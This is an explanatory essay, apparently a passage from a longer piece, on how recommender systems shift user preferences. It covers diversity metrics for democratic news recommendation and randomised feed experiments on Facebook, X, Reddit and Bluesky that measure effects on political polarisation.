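new opinion = α × innate opinion + β × current opinion + (1 − α − β) × position of the content

Without a click, the last term disappears and the other two weights increase so that they sum to 1. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.3, a user who starts at 0 and keeps seeing content at 1 moves to 0.3 after one click and eventually settles at about 0.43 if she clicks every time. If she stops clicking, she drifts back to 0. A "reactive" user cuts her probability of clicking, for example by half, each time she has moved too far from where she began.

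Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that this limits drift better than clicking at a steady rate. But when the recommendations and her friends' opinions are both far enough from her own, her probability of clicking falls to zero, so she protects her opinions by giving up the recommendations. Her friends may still pass on what they have seen. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh tested the model only in simulation. It also assumes that people notice their own drift, and it counts every change of opinion as a loss, including one due to a good argument.

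Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would put limits on the system instead. They argue that people form preferences partly through using technology, so the task is to govern a system's influence, since nobody can eliminate it. A system would pursue the user's estimated well-being subject to several constraints. For example, it should not increase factual errors that affect what she wants or worsen conflicts between her short-term wants and her long-term values, and she should endorse the result at the end. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. It would also have an influence budget:

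Σₜ d(θₜ, θₜ⁰) ≤ B, and d(θₜ, θₜ⁰) ≤ δ at every step

Here θₜ is her expected preferences under the system, θₜ⁰ is her expected preferences under a baseline, and d is the distance between them. B limits the total influence, and δ limits the distance at any one time.

The budget would limit conversions that the endorsement test might allow, but because it compares averages, it can miss large changes. If preferences are positions on a scale, a feed that was equally likely to push her far to the left or far to the right could leave her expected position unchanged and use none of the budget. Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a sketch and leave B, δ, the distance and the baseline for others to choose.

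### Is any baseline neutral?

Nearly all these proposals compare a person with some version of them that the system hasn't influenced. The main objection is that no such version exists. Preferences recorded on the day someone joins an app already reflect other apps, advertising and school. A random feed also influences users, and in the safe-shifts simulation it moved them in the opposite direction from the trained recommenders. It also depends on what creators upload, so if two-thirds of the videos are about football, a random feed will be mostly football. "Doing nothing" is also hard to define, because a feed has to show something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction but call that choice somewhat arbitrary.

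A no-intervention baseline can also preserve a harmful status quo. Kanwal and Tran concede that this baseline is inadequate when someone's existing course involves addiction, discrimination or violence. For example, a system could stay within its influence budget by doing nothing about a user's gambling addiction.

The objection defeats the idea that "natural" preferences are the right ones, but it is weaker against using baselines to detect influence. If one recommender moves teenagers towards dieting videos and another doesn't, a company can learn something important by comparing the two, without needing a neutral third recommender. Several flawed baselines are also better than one, since a shift that looks large against all of them is harder to dismiss. Using no baseline is also a value judgement, because it gives changes in preference a weight of zero, so any gain in engagement can outweigh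 them.

A baseline can't show whether a shift in preferences is welcome. Someone who has discovered chess may be as far from her old tastes as someone who has discovered conspiracy theories. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) concludes that preferences which change and depend on context cannot be the target for a system with a broad range of uses. It proposes holding each system to standards suited to its social role and agreed by the people it affects. That would explain the difference between Diana and Bob, since a personal trainer's job includes nagging clients who have asked for it, and nobody gave Bob's recommender the job of converting him. The proposal is harder to apply to an ordinary feed, because people disagree about whether its role is closer to a newsagent's, an editor's or a friend's, and different kinds of influence are acceptable from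 each.

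## Ranking for a diversity of viewpoints

A news site's recommender has a clearer purpose than an ordinary feed, because people expect journalism to serve democracy. But democratic theorists disagree about what citizens need from the news, so they would also disagree about which articles make up a diverse list.

### Four models of a democratic recommender

Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, describes how a recommender should work under different theories of democracy. The liberal model puts individual freedom first. Citizens may spend their time on cat videos and celebrities, as long as they choose this themselves and know enough to vote at election time. A liberal recommender follows users' interests, lets them change its settings and doesn't nudge them. It may give popular opinions more prominence, but it shouldn't deliberately exclude any opinion.

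On the participatory model, democracy depends on citizens taking part in public life. The recommender should therefore show people what they ought to know, cover the main viewpoints in proportion, and explain issues in a way that suits each reader. Helberger suggests that it could nudge someone who reads a lot of celebrity news to try political news. Nadia's app nudged her in much the same way, but for advertising revenue and without telling her. Helberger wants news organisations to be open about the editorial logic behind such nudges, and admits that education can be hard to distinguish from manipulation.

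The deliberative model assumes that people work out their opinions by engaging with those who disagree. A deliberative recommender gives opposing views equal space and favours a calm, rational tone. It needs personalisation, though critics often blame personalisation for hiding other people's opinions, because finding arguments that would challenge a reader requires information about what she already thinks. The critical model, which Helberger only sketches, is based on the objection that norms of civility and reasonableness can silence people with less power. A critical recommender promotes marginalised voices and makes room for emotional or provocative articles.

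Suppose that four of every seven articles a news site publishes about the congestion charge present the case of its supporters, two present the case of shopkeepers who oppose it, and one presents the case of night cleaners who want an exemption. If the site recommends 21 of these articles to Ben over a month, three of the models would divide them as follows.

| Model | Supporters | Shopkeepers | Cleaners |
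|---|---|---|---|
| Participatory (in proportion) | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Deliberative (equal) | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Critical (in inverse proportion) | 3 | 6 | 12 |

A liberal recommender might show him none of the 21 until the week of the vote, if he would rather read about football.

Helberger concludes that there is no gold standard for diverse recommendations. *Recommenders with a Mission* (Vrijenhoek, Kaya and colleagues, 2021) leaves each media company to choose a model that fits its mission. There are also options beyond the four models. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* (2022) argues that research on news recommenders has relied too much on liberal and deliberative theory and neglected agonism, a family of theories that treat conflict as a permanent part of democratic politics.

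### Why different topics are not enough

Computer scientists have usually measured diversity without reference to any of these purposes. The most common measure is the average distance between the items in a list:

diversity = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ d(i, k)

Here n is the number of items, d(i, k) is the distance between items i and k, and the sum covers every pair. The distance typically depends on how much the items' words or topics differ. This works well for an ambiguous search. Vrijenhoek, Kaya and colleagues point out that someone who searches for "orange" should get results about the colour, the fruit, the telecom company, the Dutch royal family and the river in Namibia.

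Measuring diversity by word overlap works badly for opinions. An editorial for a congestion charge and one against it use many of the same words, so they count as similar. A list with one of the editorials, a match report and a recipe for plum cake would score as highly diverse. Replacing the recipe with the other editorial would lower the score, even though it would show the reader a second viewpoint.

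### The five RADio measures

*RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) instead compares the make-up of a list with something outside it, such as the articles the site had available. It defines five measures, and a low score on any of them means that the list closely resembles what it is compared with. Which scores are desirable depends on the democratic model.

| Measure | What it looks at in the list | What it compares this with | Scores the models call for |
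|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Topics and reading difficulty | The user's reading history | Liberal: low for both. Participatory: high for topics, low for difficulty |
| Fragmentation | News events covered | Other users' lists | Liberal: high. Participatory and deliberative: low |
| Activation | Strength of emotion | Available articles | Deliberative: low. Participatory: medium. Critical: high |
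| Representation | Viewpoints | Available articles | Participatory: in proportion. Deliberative: equal. Critical: inverse |
| Alternative voices | Share of people from minority groups | Available articles | Participatory: medium. Critical: high |

All five use the same formula, a version of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let Q be the shares of each category in the list, P the shares in the comparison, and M the average of the two. Then

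divergence = √( H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q) ), where H(X) = −Σ x log₂ x

H is the entropy, which is highest when the categories have equal shares. The divergence is 0 if the list and the comparison have identical shares, and 1 if they have no category in common.

People are less likely to see items further down a list, so RADio gives each item a weight of 1/rank. The first item counts fully, the second half, and the fifth a fifth. Suppose half of the available articles take viewpoint A and half take viewpoint B, and a user gets a list in the order A, A, A, B, B.

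| | Share of A | Share of B | Divergence before the square root | RADio score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positions count equally | 60% | 40% | 0.007 | 0.085 |
| Positions weighted by 1/rank | 80% | 20% | 0.075 | 0.27 |

The list is nearly balanced by article count, but a reader who starts at the top and soon stops sees an unbalanced selection.

Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues tested the measures on six weeks of Microsoft News data covering a million users. Four neural recommenders scored between 0.12 and 0.14 on representation, while a recommender that picked articles at random scored 0.26. A random choice favours no party, so its score must reflect chance. In a list of ten, the top article accounts for about a third of the weight, and a single list can hardly match the whole supply. A newsroom whose recommender scored 0.26 could not tell from that number whether the system was biased.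 It would first need to average each party's share across many lists.

The divergence also doesn't show whether a list over-represents or under-represents a minority. Suppose 80% of the available articles quote only people from the majority and 20% quote people from a minority. With equal weights, a list that gives the minority half of its places scores 0.27, and a list that leaves the minority out scores 0.33. The critical model calls for a high score on alternative voices, so an editor who went by the score alone would prefer the list with no minority voices.

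### Who labels the viewpoints

A computer can calculate a divergence only after someone has sorted the articles into categories. In the Microsoft News test, the software measured representation by which politicians and parties an article mentioned. This is a poor guide to viewpoint, because an article attacking the government also mentions it. For alternative voices, the software counted a named person as a minority voice if it could not link them to a Wikipedia page. That rule would count a little-known dentist from the majority population as a minority voice, but not a famous campaigner for minority rights. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues call their labelling an imperfect approximation and say that they had no correct labels to check it against. They also note that the formula treats all parties as equally different, so two left-wing parties are as far apart as the far left and the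 far right.

Better software would not always settle which groups count as separate viewpoints. Equal representation would give the night cleaners a third of the articles if they count as a viewpoint of their own, but only a share of the opponents' half if they count as opponents of the charge. People who disagree about the charge may well disagree about how to classify the cleaners.

RADio has a similar problem when it measures representation against the articles a site has available, because Helberger's participatory recommender is meant to reflect the ideas in society. If most of a newspaper's columnists drive to work, a list can match the available articles perfectly and still misrepresent the town's views.

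Balance between viewpoints can also promote falsehoods. If some articles falsely say that ambulances will have to pay the charge, equal representation would give that claim as much space as the truth. Measuring balance against the supply of articles does not help, since anyone can increase the supply of their own view by publishing enough of them. The usual answer is to balance opinions about what the town should do, but not factual claims about the charge. That seems right, although many disputes mix the two. Shopkeepers and supporters may disagree about the charge mainly because they forecast different effects on trade. Somebody has to judge which forecasts are credible before anyone can balance the list.

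### Re-ranking by framing: the Blendle study

One way to use a measure of diversity is to reorder the relevant articles that an ordinary recommender finds. Mulder, Inel and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces*, did this on Blendle, a Dutch service that sells articles from many publishers. They drew on framing, which means making some aspects of an issue more prominent than others. On a common definition, a frame includes a problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a recommended remedy. For example, an article might warn of a second wave of coronavirus, attribute it to government policy, criticise the response as too late, and call for measures that start automatically at a set level of infection.

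Opinion pieces tend to follow that order. The software therefore looked for the problem in the title and opening paragraphs, for causes and judgements in the body, and for remedies at the end. It compared articles on each of the four elements and combined the results into one distance. Re-ranking then built the list one article at a time, each time choosing the one with the highest value of

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest article already chosen

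The parameter λ sets the balance between relevance and difference in the re-ranking, from only relevance at λ = 1 to only difference at λ = 0. In a test on 214 articles, lowering λ from 1 to 0 raised average diversity from 0.55 to 0.79 and cut relevance from 0.58 to 0.27. The gain in diversity is less convincing than it looks because the score measured distance between topics and relied partly on the same topic model as the re-ranking. The method also drew on fewer publishers, apparently because it kept choosing the same few unusual articles.

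The field study lasted two weeks and involved 2,076 users. Half the users saw three recommendations chosen for relevance (λ = 1), and the other half saw three chosen for difference (λ = 0). The recommendations appeared below 24 articles, 18 of which were about coronavirus.

| | Relevance | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per set of three recommendations | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Clicks per recommended article | 0.11 | 0.087 |

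Only the first difference was statistically significant. Users in both groups were about equally likely to finish a recommended article they had opened and to mark it as a favourite. Mulder and colleagues conclude that people are willing to read diverse recommendations. In an earlier study with 15 readers, two-thirds preferred an ordinary recommendation to a diversified one.

The conclusion is fair, within limits. Ignoring relevance entirely is an extreme test, and it reduced clicks by about a fifth. A setting between 0 and 1 might reduce them less. But Mulder and colleagues chose people who often clicked on recommendations, and they did not ask readers whether they noticed any difference in viewpoint. Readers clicked on nothing in three-quarters of the diversified sets, so most of the extra diversity went unread. Presentation also seemed to matter, since readers in the diversified group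 were more likely to open articles that had a picture or that many others had marked as favourites.

Newer software sorts articles by a fixed list of frames. Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025), in *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, use 15, including economics, morality, and crime and punishment. Under this scheme, a headline about interest-free loans for immigrants has an economic frame, and one about a law that unfairly targets Hispanics has a fairness frame. The recommender's score is

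relevance + λ × similarity to the frames the user has clicked on before

A negative λ favours unfamiliar frames. In tests on past data from Portuguese-language and Danish news, the method increased users' exposure to frames they had not clicked on by up to 50%. But the software that assigned the frames was right only 67% of the time on American news and 53% on Portuguese-language news, and it was especially weak on morality and fairness, so some of the "new" frames were probably mislabelled old ones. Frames also differ from positions, since two articles can both treat immigration as an economic issue and reach opposite conclusions.

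### Setting the shares in advance: D-RDW

Re-ranking can only rearrange what the first recommender found. *D-RDW* (Li, Heitz and colleagues, 2025) introduces diversity earlier and lets editors set the shares directly. It starts from a network that links each user to the articles she has clicked on. A random walk of three steps goes from Ana to an article she read, then to someone else who read it, and then to another article that person read. The candidates are the articles reached by such walks, except those Ana has already seen. New articles have no readers yet, so the system links them to the readers of the three most similar older articles.

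The system then chooses 20 candidates that fit the editors' targets. In mathematical terms, it

maximises Σ cᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ xᵢ = 20, Σ gᵢxᵢ = 3, and so on

where xᵢ is 1 if the list includes article i and 0 if it doesn't, cᵢ is how likely the walk is to reach the article, and gᵢ is 1 if the article mentions governing parties but not the opposition. If too few candidates fit, the system takes longer walks, and as a last resort it fills the gaps with random articles.

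Li and colleagues tested the method on data from Ekstra Bladet, a Danish tabloid. Their targets differed greatly from what the paper had published.

| Parties the article mentions | Share of available articles | Target share | Places in a list of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government only | 2.7% | 15% | 3 |
| Opposition only | 0.9% | 15% | 3 |
| Government and opposition | 0.4% | 15% | 3 |
| Independent or foreign | 17.0% | 15% | 3 |
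| None | 79.1% | 40% | 8 |

D-RDW met these targets for party balance, as did two methods of re-ranking the output of neural recommenders. D-RDW's main advantages were that it used less than a hundredth of the energy in training and that users' lists had more news stories in common, with a fragmentation score of 0.39 against about 0.6 for the re-ranked lists. It predicted clicks about as well as the neural recommenders, but none of them did much better than guessing.

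If the same share of the roughly 4,400 articles available in the test mentioned both sides, only about 18 did, and every user's list needed three of them. Everyone would then be reading the same few articles, which is the diversity paradox again. A deliberative editor might welcome that as the basis for a common debate, but it would also give a few writers a great deal of influence.

Li and colleagues describe their settings as one possible version of the deliberative model. They treated a high activation score as desirable because they wanted a wide range of emotions, whereas RADio associates the deliberative model with a low score. Helberger's account supports both choices, since it includes a diversity of emotions and a preference for a rational tone. Two teams can therefore start from the same theory and give their recommenders opposite targets. Li and colleagues tested D-RDW only on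 past data, and nobody has yet shown whether readers would want either version.

### What newsrooms made of the measures

Ekstra Bladet's staff would probably not have chosen those party targets. *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations* (Vrijenhoek, 2026) describes workshops in which the newspaper's editors, engineers and business staff designed measures for their recommender. They cared little about representing parties equally. One participant said "It's not our job", and associated equal time with public service broadcasting. They wanted each set of recommendations to reflect the newspaper's usual mix of subjects, include some surprises, keep serious news near the top, and help stories on niche subjects find their readers.

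Vrijenhoek's team turned these wishes into measures and applied them to four recommenders, including D-RDW, using Ekstra Bladet's public data. Staff mostly read the graphs correctly but lacked confidence, and one said "I think I'm not clever enough to interpret this." They also wanted to know what they could do about a bad score. Some measures no longer seemed right once staff saw them in use. They had planned to count hard news as newsworthy, then decided that newsworthiness depends on the moment. Drones, for example, had been a niche subject until people spotted Russian ones over Copenhagen. Someone could keep an updated list of such subjects, but participants said nobody at the newspaper would do it.

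Vrijenhoek also interviewed staff at a public broadcaster, a news organisation and a library in the Netherlands, and found that their ideas of diversity varied greatly even though all three serve the public. This counts against any universal diversity score, but measuring diversity is still worthwhile because recommenders have slants that nobody chose. Among systems trained on the same Microsoft News data, Vrijenhoek found one that favoured sport and another that almost always put food and recipes in the top three.

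A liberal would object that ranking for diversity replaces readers' choices with editors' norms. Editors can reply that they have always decided what goes on the front page. That is reasonable for a newspaper, because readers know roughly what it stands for and can buy another. The reply is weaker when the selection is personalised, since readers can't compare their page with everyone else's. It is weaker still for a social network that has few good rivals and no editorial position that users have accepted.

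### Bridging-based ranking

Social networks also lack reliable labels for what billions of posts say. Bridging-based ranking avoids the need for them. It looks at who approves of an item and rewards items that people on opposing sides both like. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. In its basic form, the system explains each rating like this:

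rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint

The system infers viewpoints from the pattern of ratings alone, which is possible because people who share a viewpoint tend to like the same notes. The last term accounts for approval that comes from raters sharing the note's viewpoint. The helpfulness term reflects the remaining approval, and X publishes a note only if this term is high enough.

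Suppose 80 raters lean left and 20 lean right. All the left-leaning raters find note A helpful and none of the right-leaning raters do, while 60% of each group find note B helpful. Note A wins a simple vote by 80 to 60. A simplified version of bridging leaves out the average and the raters' generosity, and sets the two groups' viewpoints at −1 and +1. Note A then has a helpfulness of 0.5 and a viewpoint of −0.5, which reproduces its ratings of 1 from the left and 0 from the right. Note B has a helpfulness of 0.6 and a viewpoint of 0, so it ranks first, and the larger group can't win by numbers alone.

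Ranking ordinary posts in the same way would not make a feed diverse, because bridging scores each post separately and diversity is a property of the whole list. For example, the posts about the congestion charge with the broadest approval might all explain when it applies and how to pay. A feed of these posts would be useful and civil but would contain no argument for or against the charge. Bridging also disadvantages minorities whose views most people dislike, which is the opposite of what the critical model requires. The basic version accounts for only the main line of disagreement, so if the town divides over cars, the cleaners' complaint about wages may not count as a separate viewpoint.

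Bridging does not guarantee accuracy either. It can stop one side from publishing a misleading note just by outnumbering the other, but it can also hold back a correct note that one side refuses to rate as helpful.

A site could combine the two methods by first reserving places for supporters, shopkeepers and cleaners, then filling each group's places with whichever of its articles the other two groups rate most highly. Ben would still read arguments he disagrees with, but in versions that people on his own side thought were worth reading.

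## What feed experiments show about opinions and polarisation

Designers who rank for diversity or bridging hope to change how citizens deal with disagreement, so they assume that a feed's order affects what people think or feel. Researchers have tested this by randomly assigning real users to different feeds and surveying them afterwards. They most often measure affective polarisation, which is dislike of political opponents rather than disagreement with them on policy. They usually do this with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party's supporters from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

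### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Academics ran the first large experiments with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US presidential election. They had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied echo chambers on Facebook in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. For the median American user, 50.4% of the content they saw came from their own political side and 14.7% from the other side, with the rest from sources without a clear leaning. In an experiment with 23,377 consenting users, Facebook showed posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feeds of a randomly chosen group for three months. Such posts fell to 36.2% of what this group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group.

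The treated users saw less uncivil language but only slightly more content from the other side, because most of the replacement content came from neutral sources. Their attitudes did not measurably change on any of eight measures, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

A second experiment gave people chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* that these users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less incivility. After three months, neither their polarisation nor their political knowledge had changed significantly.

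These results gave good reason to doubt that feed algorithms matter much in politics. But participants in both experiments had already been using the algorithm, possibly for years, and removing it may not undo any effects it had when they first started using it.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed, the default, and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. The researchers recruited 4,965 active American users, about a quarter of whom were on the chronological feed. They randomly assigned each user to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Users assigned to the feed they already had served as comparison groups.

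The table gives the effects of switching in standard deviations. None of those in the last column is statistically significant.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
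| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who didn't switch. Those who switched did not change party or come to feel differently about the two parties. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no effect. A small sample does not explain this, since that comparison involved 3,759 people, while the comparison among chronological feed users involved only 1,206.

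To explain the asymmetry, Gauthier and colleagues compared the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would each have seen in each feed. In the algorithmic feed, conservative posts appeared about 20% more often and liberal posts 3% more often. Posts from political activists appeared 27% more often, while posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often. People who switched the algorithm on also started following more conservative activists.

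Following an account has lasting effects. If someone follows five activists because the algorithm showed her their posts, she will still get those posts after she goes back to a chronological feed. The data fit this explanation. After seven weeks on the algorithm, people's chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched to it. Switching the algorithm off did not change whom people followed. If Facebook works the same way, this could explain why chronological feeds had no political effect there. A chronological feed is also a poor measure of what a user would choose without the algorithm, because past recommendations helped determine whom the user follows.

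The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the change in opinions. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of the people who had started on the chronological feed. In this group, 11.7% of those who switched followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't, a difference of about ten people. The people on the chronological feed had also chosen it over the default, so they may have cared more about controlling what they saw and reacted differently to the algorithm for that reason. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers had no measure of personality.

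The conservative direction of the shift is probably specific to X in 2023. The shift seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Another kind of experiment keeps the platform's algorithm but changes where one kind of content appears in the feed. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that re-ranks a user's X feed before it appears on the screen. A language model checks each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four of them counts as hostile.

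In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users took part for ten days. Their feeds were unchanged for the first three days. They were randomly assigned to one of two experiments, each with its own control group. In one, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, it added hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds.

| Experiment | Participants | Exposure to hostile posts | Warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
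|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 727 | −91% | +2.11 degrees | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More hostile posts | 529 | +23% | −2.48 degrees | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Both intervals almost reach zero, so the true effects could be tiny or about twice the estimates. But chance is a less likely explanation when the results of two separate experiments go in opposite directions, as predicted. People shown fewer hostile posts also reported less anger (by about 5 points out of 100) and less sadness (by about 4) while scrolling. The survey after the experiment found no lasting difference in emotions.

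Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth to about three years of growth in American affective polarisation. The comparison conveys the size of the effect but can mislead about its duration. The national trend has lasted for decades, whereas the researchers measured this effect the day after a week of treatment, and it may have faded soon afterwards.

It is unclear how much engagement a platform would lose by making feeds less hostile. The 2024 version of the paper found no significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts. The final version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, appeared in *Science* in 2025, and The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes.

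### Five rankers on three platforms

A one-week experiment on one platform can't show whether such effects last or occur elsewhere. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a similar extension to change the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X users between September 2024 and February 2025. They picked three entries from a contest for ideas and added two rankers of their own. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five rankers or to a control group with unchanged feeds. The table gives the change in an index of affective polarisation, in standard deviations.

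| Ranker | What it did | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | No clear change |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, but also moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy political stereotypes, such as a conservative taking a liberal position | No clear change |
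| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value | No clear change |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources of varied leanings, matched to the user's interests | −0.044 |
| All five combined | | −0.027 |

The combined effect includes a 1.5-degree fall in the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party, partly because people felt cooler towards their own. Someone who comes to dislike both parties equally counts as less polarised on this index, but that is not quite what most people want from a healthier feed. However, participants also became slightly more likely to say that most people can be trusted.

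The rankers had no significant effect on support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side, well-being or knowledge of the news, which even Add News did not improve. With ten primary outcomes, one result at the 5% level could easily be chance. The estimates for all five rankers point towards less polarisation, but they are not independent because they share a control group.

Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Diverse Approval was the exception, reducing time on X with no clear effect on the other two platforms. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes the reason for the differences between platforms as unknown. The title's claim about engagement fits the results on X better than those on Facebook. The increase on X shows that a company's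 existing ranking may not be the best available even for keeping people on the platform.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, a larger change than the fall in polarisation. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers accounted for most of this decline. The ranker that both downranked toxic posts and promoted bridging ones looks like the best of the five, because it reduced polarisation without clearly worsening people's experience. But the experiment was too small to establish that any ranker was better than another.

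Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranker for everyone. It would reach people's phones, users would see friends who had also become less hostile, and creators would have a reason to write more constructively. This is plausible, although creators might also learn to write posts that the ranker rates as constructive but that aren't.

### What people believe about each other

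People may dislike their opponents partly because they have a false idea of what others think. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment that studied these beliefs on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed imitated the engagement ranking of large platforms, and another was chronological. The third, which the team called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of extreme users and of people who post a lot.

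The engagement feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), published by Brady's business school, reports that these users overestimated the hostility.

They also underestimated how tolerant their network was of toxic posts, even though they saw more such posts. The researchers had not expected this. (Northwestern's account quotes Brady as saying the reverse, but the reverse would not have been a surprise.) Brady suggests that toxic posts often draw angry replies, which readers take as a sign of general disapproval.

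People with the diversified feed saw less outrage and toxicity than people with the engagement feed, and judged the norms around them more accurately. After the election, they also said they enjoyed Bluesky more. The engagement feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. However, Bluesky's users lean left, and the researchers built the engagement feed themselves. A commercial platform's version, refined over years, might be more enjoyable and harder for a diversified feed to outperform.

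### Why the results differ

The findings on affective polarisation conflict less than they seem to. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but the five rankers' combined effect was less than a quarter of that. If reducing like-minded content on Facebook had reduced polarisation by the same amount, their experiment would probably not have detected it.

The experiments also changed different aspects of the feed. Meta's researchers changed which sources people saw, but a post from the other side can be thoughtful or insulting. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team thinks this is the most likely reason its results differ from Meta's. Piccardi's extension directly targeted hostile posts, including those from accounts the user followed, which a chronological feed would have kept.

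Politics also takes up much more of some feeds than others. For the median Facebook user in 2020, 6.9% of posts were about politics or social issues. In the X feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected, about half the posts were political. The two studies defined political content differently, but re-ranking a typical Facebook feed must mostly have moved non-political posts, such as family photos and posts from hobby groups.

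Results also depend on which outcome a study measures. People form their feelings about the two parties over many years, so seven weeks of a different feed may do little to change them. Many people have less settled views about a new criminal investigation or a foreign war. A study of X's algorithm that measured only affective polarisation would have found no political effect.

The samples could bias the results in either direction. The extensions worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their usual feeds on their phones, which probably made the effects smaller. But Piccardi's team excluded people whose feeds were less than 5% political, more than a quarter of those screened, so the effect on an average user may be smaller than the one measured. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension for the five-ranker experiment, only 9,386 kept it for a week and entered the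 analysis. Participants in all these studies had agreed to take part and lived in the United States, which has two main parties and unusually bitter elections.

### Is reducing polarisation a form of steering?

A platform that ranks posts to make people feel warmer towards their opponents is steering them, because someone else has chosen the outcome. Users may also find this steering hard to notice. In Piccardi's experiment, 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. They had at least agreed to take part in an experiment, which a platform's ordinary users would not have done.

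Nor is warmth always the right response. If a party's leaders support political violence, a voter may have good reason to feel cold towards them. A ranking that hides the evidence would make the voter feel better by leaving them less informed. The costs may also fall unevenly. The ranker that moved toxic posts down scored each item roughly as

bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

where persuasion covers rhetorical devices such as moral outrage. Suppose a night cleaner writes a thoughtful but furious post about the congestion charge, which scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.5 for persuasion and 0.1 for toxicity. Her total is 0.3, so she ranks below a bland post that scores 0.4 for bridging and 0 for the rest. The software can't tell whether her anger is justified.

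In Piccardi's experiment, moving hostile posts down the feed cut people's exposure to them by 91%, so for most readers the result was close to removal. One defence of re-ranking is that every post remains available. Chenyan Jia, a co-author of Piccardi's, makes this point in Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power*, explaining that concerns about censorship led the team to re-rank posts rather than remove them.

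Stray and colleagues reply that they want to make conflict constructive, not to eliminate it or enforce agreement. This is a better answer because it lets people keep disagreeing about policy as strongly as before. But someone still has to decide which conflict is constructive, and the furious cleaner might object to the decision.

The strongest reply comes from the Bluesky experiment. Brady told Kellogg Insight that his team aimed for "representativeness" and was not judging which content was good. A small number of extreme users produce much of the toxic content, and engagement ranking makes them look typical. A feed that corrects this impression gives people better evidence about their fellow citizens and leaves them to decide how to feel. Autonomy requires this kind of understanding, and engagement ranking undermines it without anyone having chosen to mislead.

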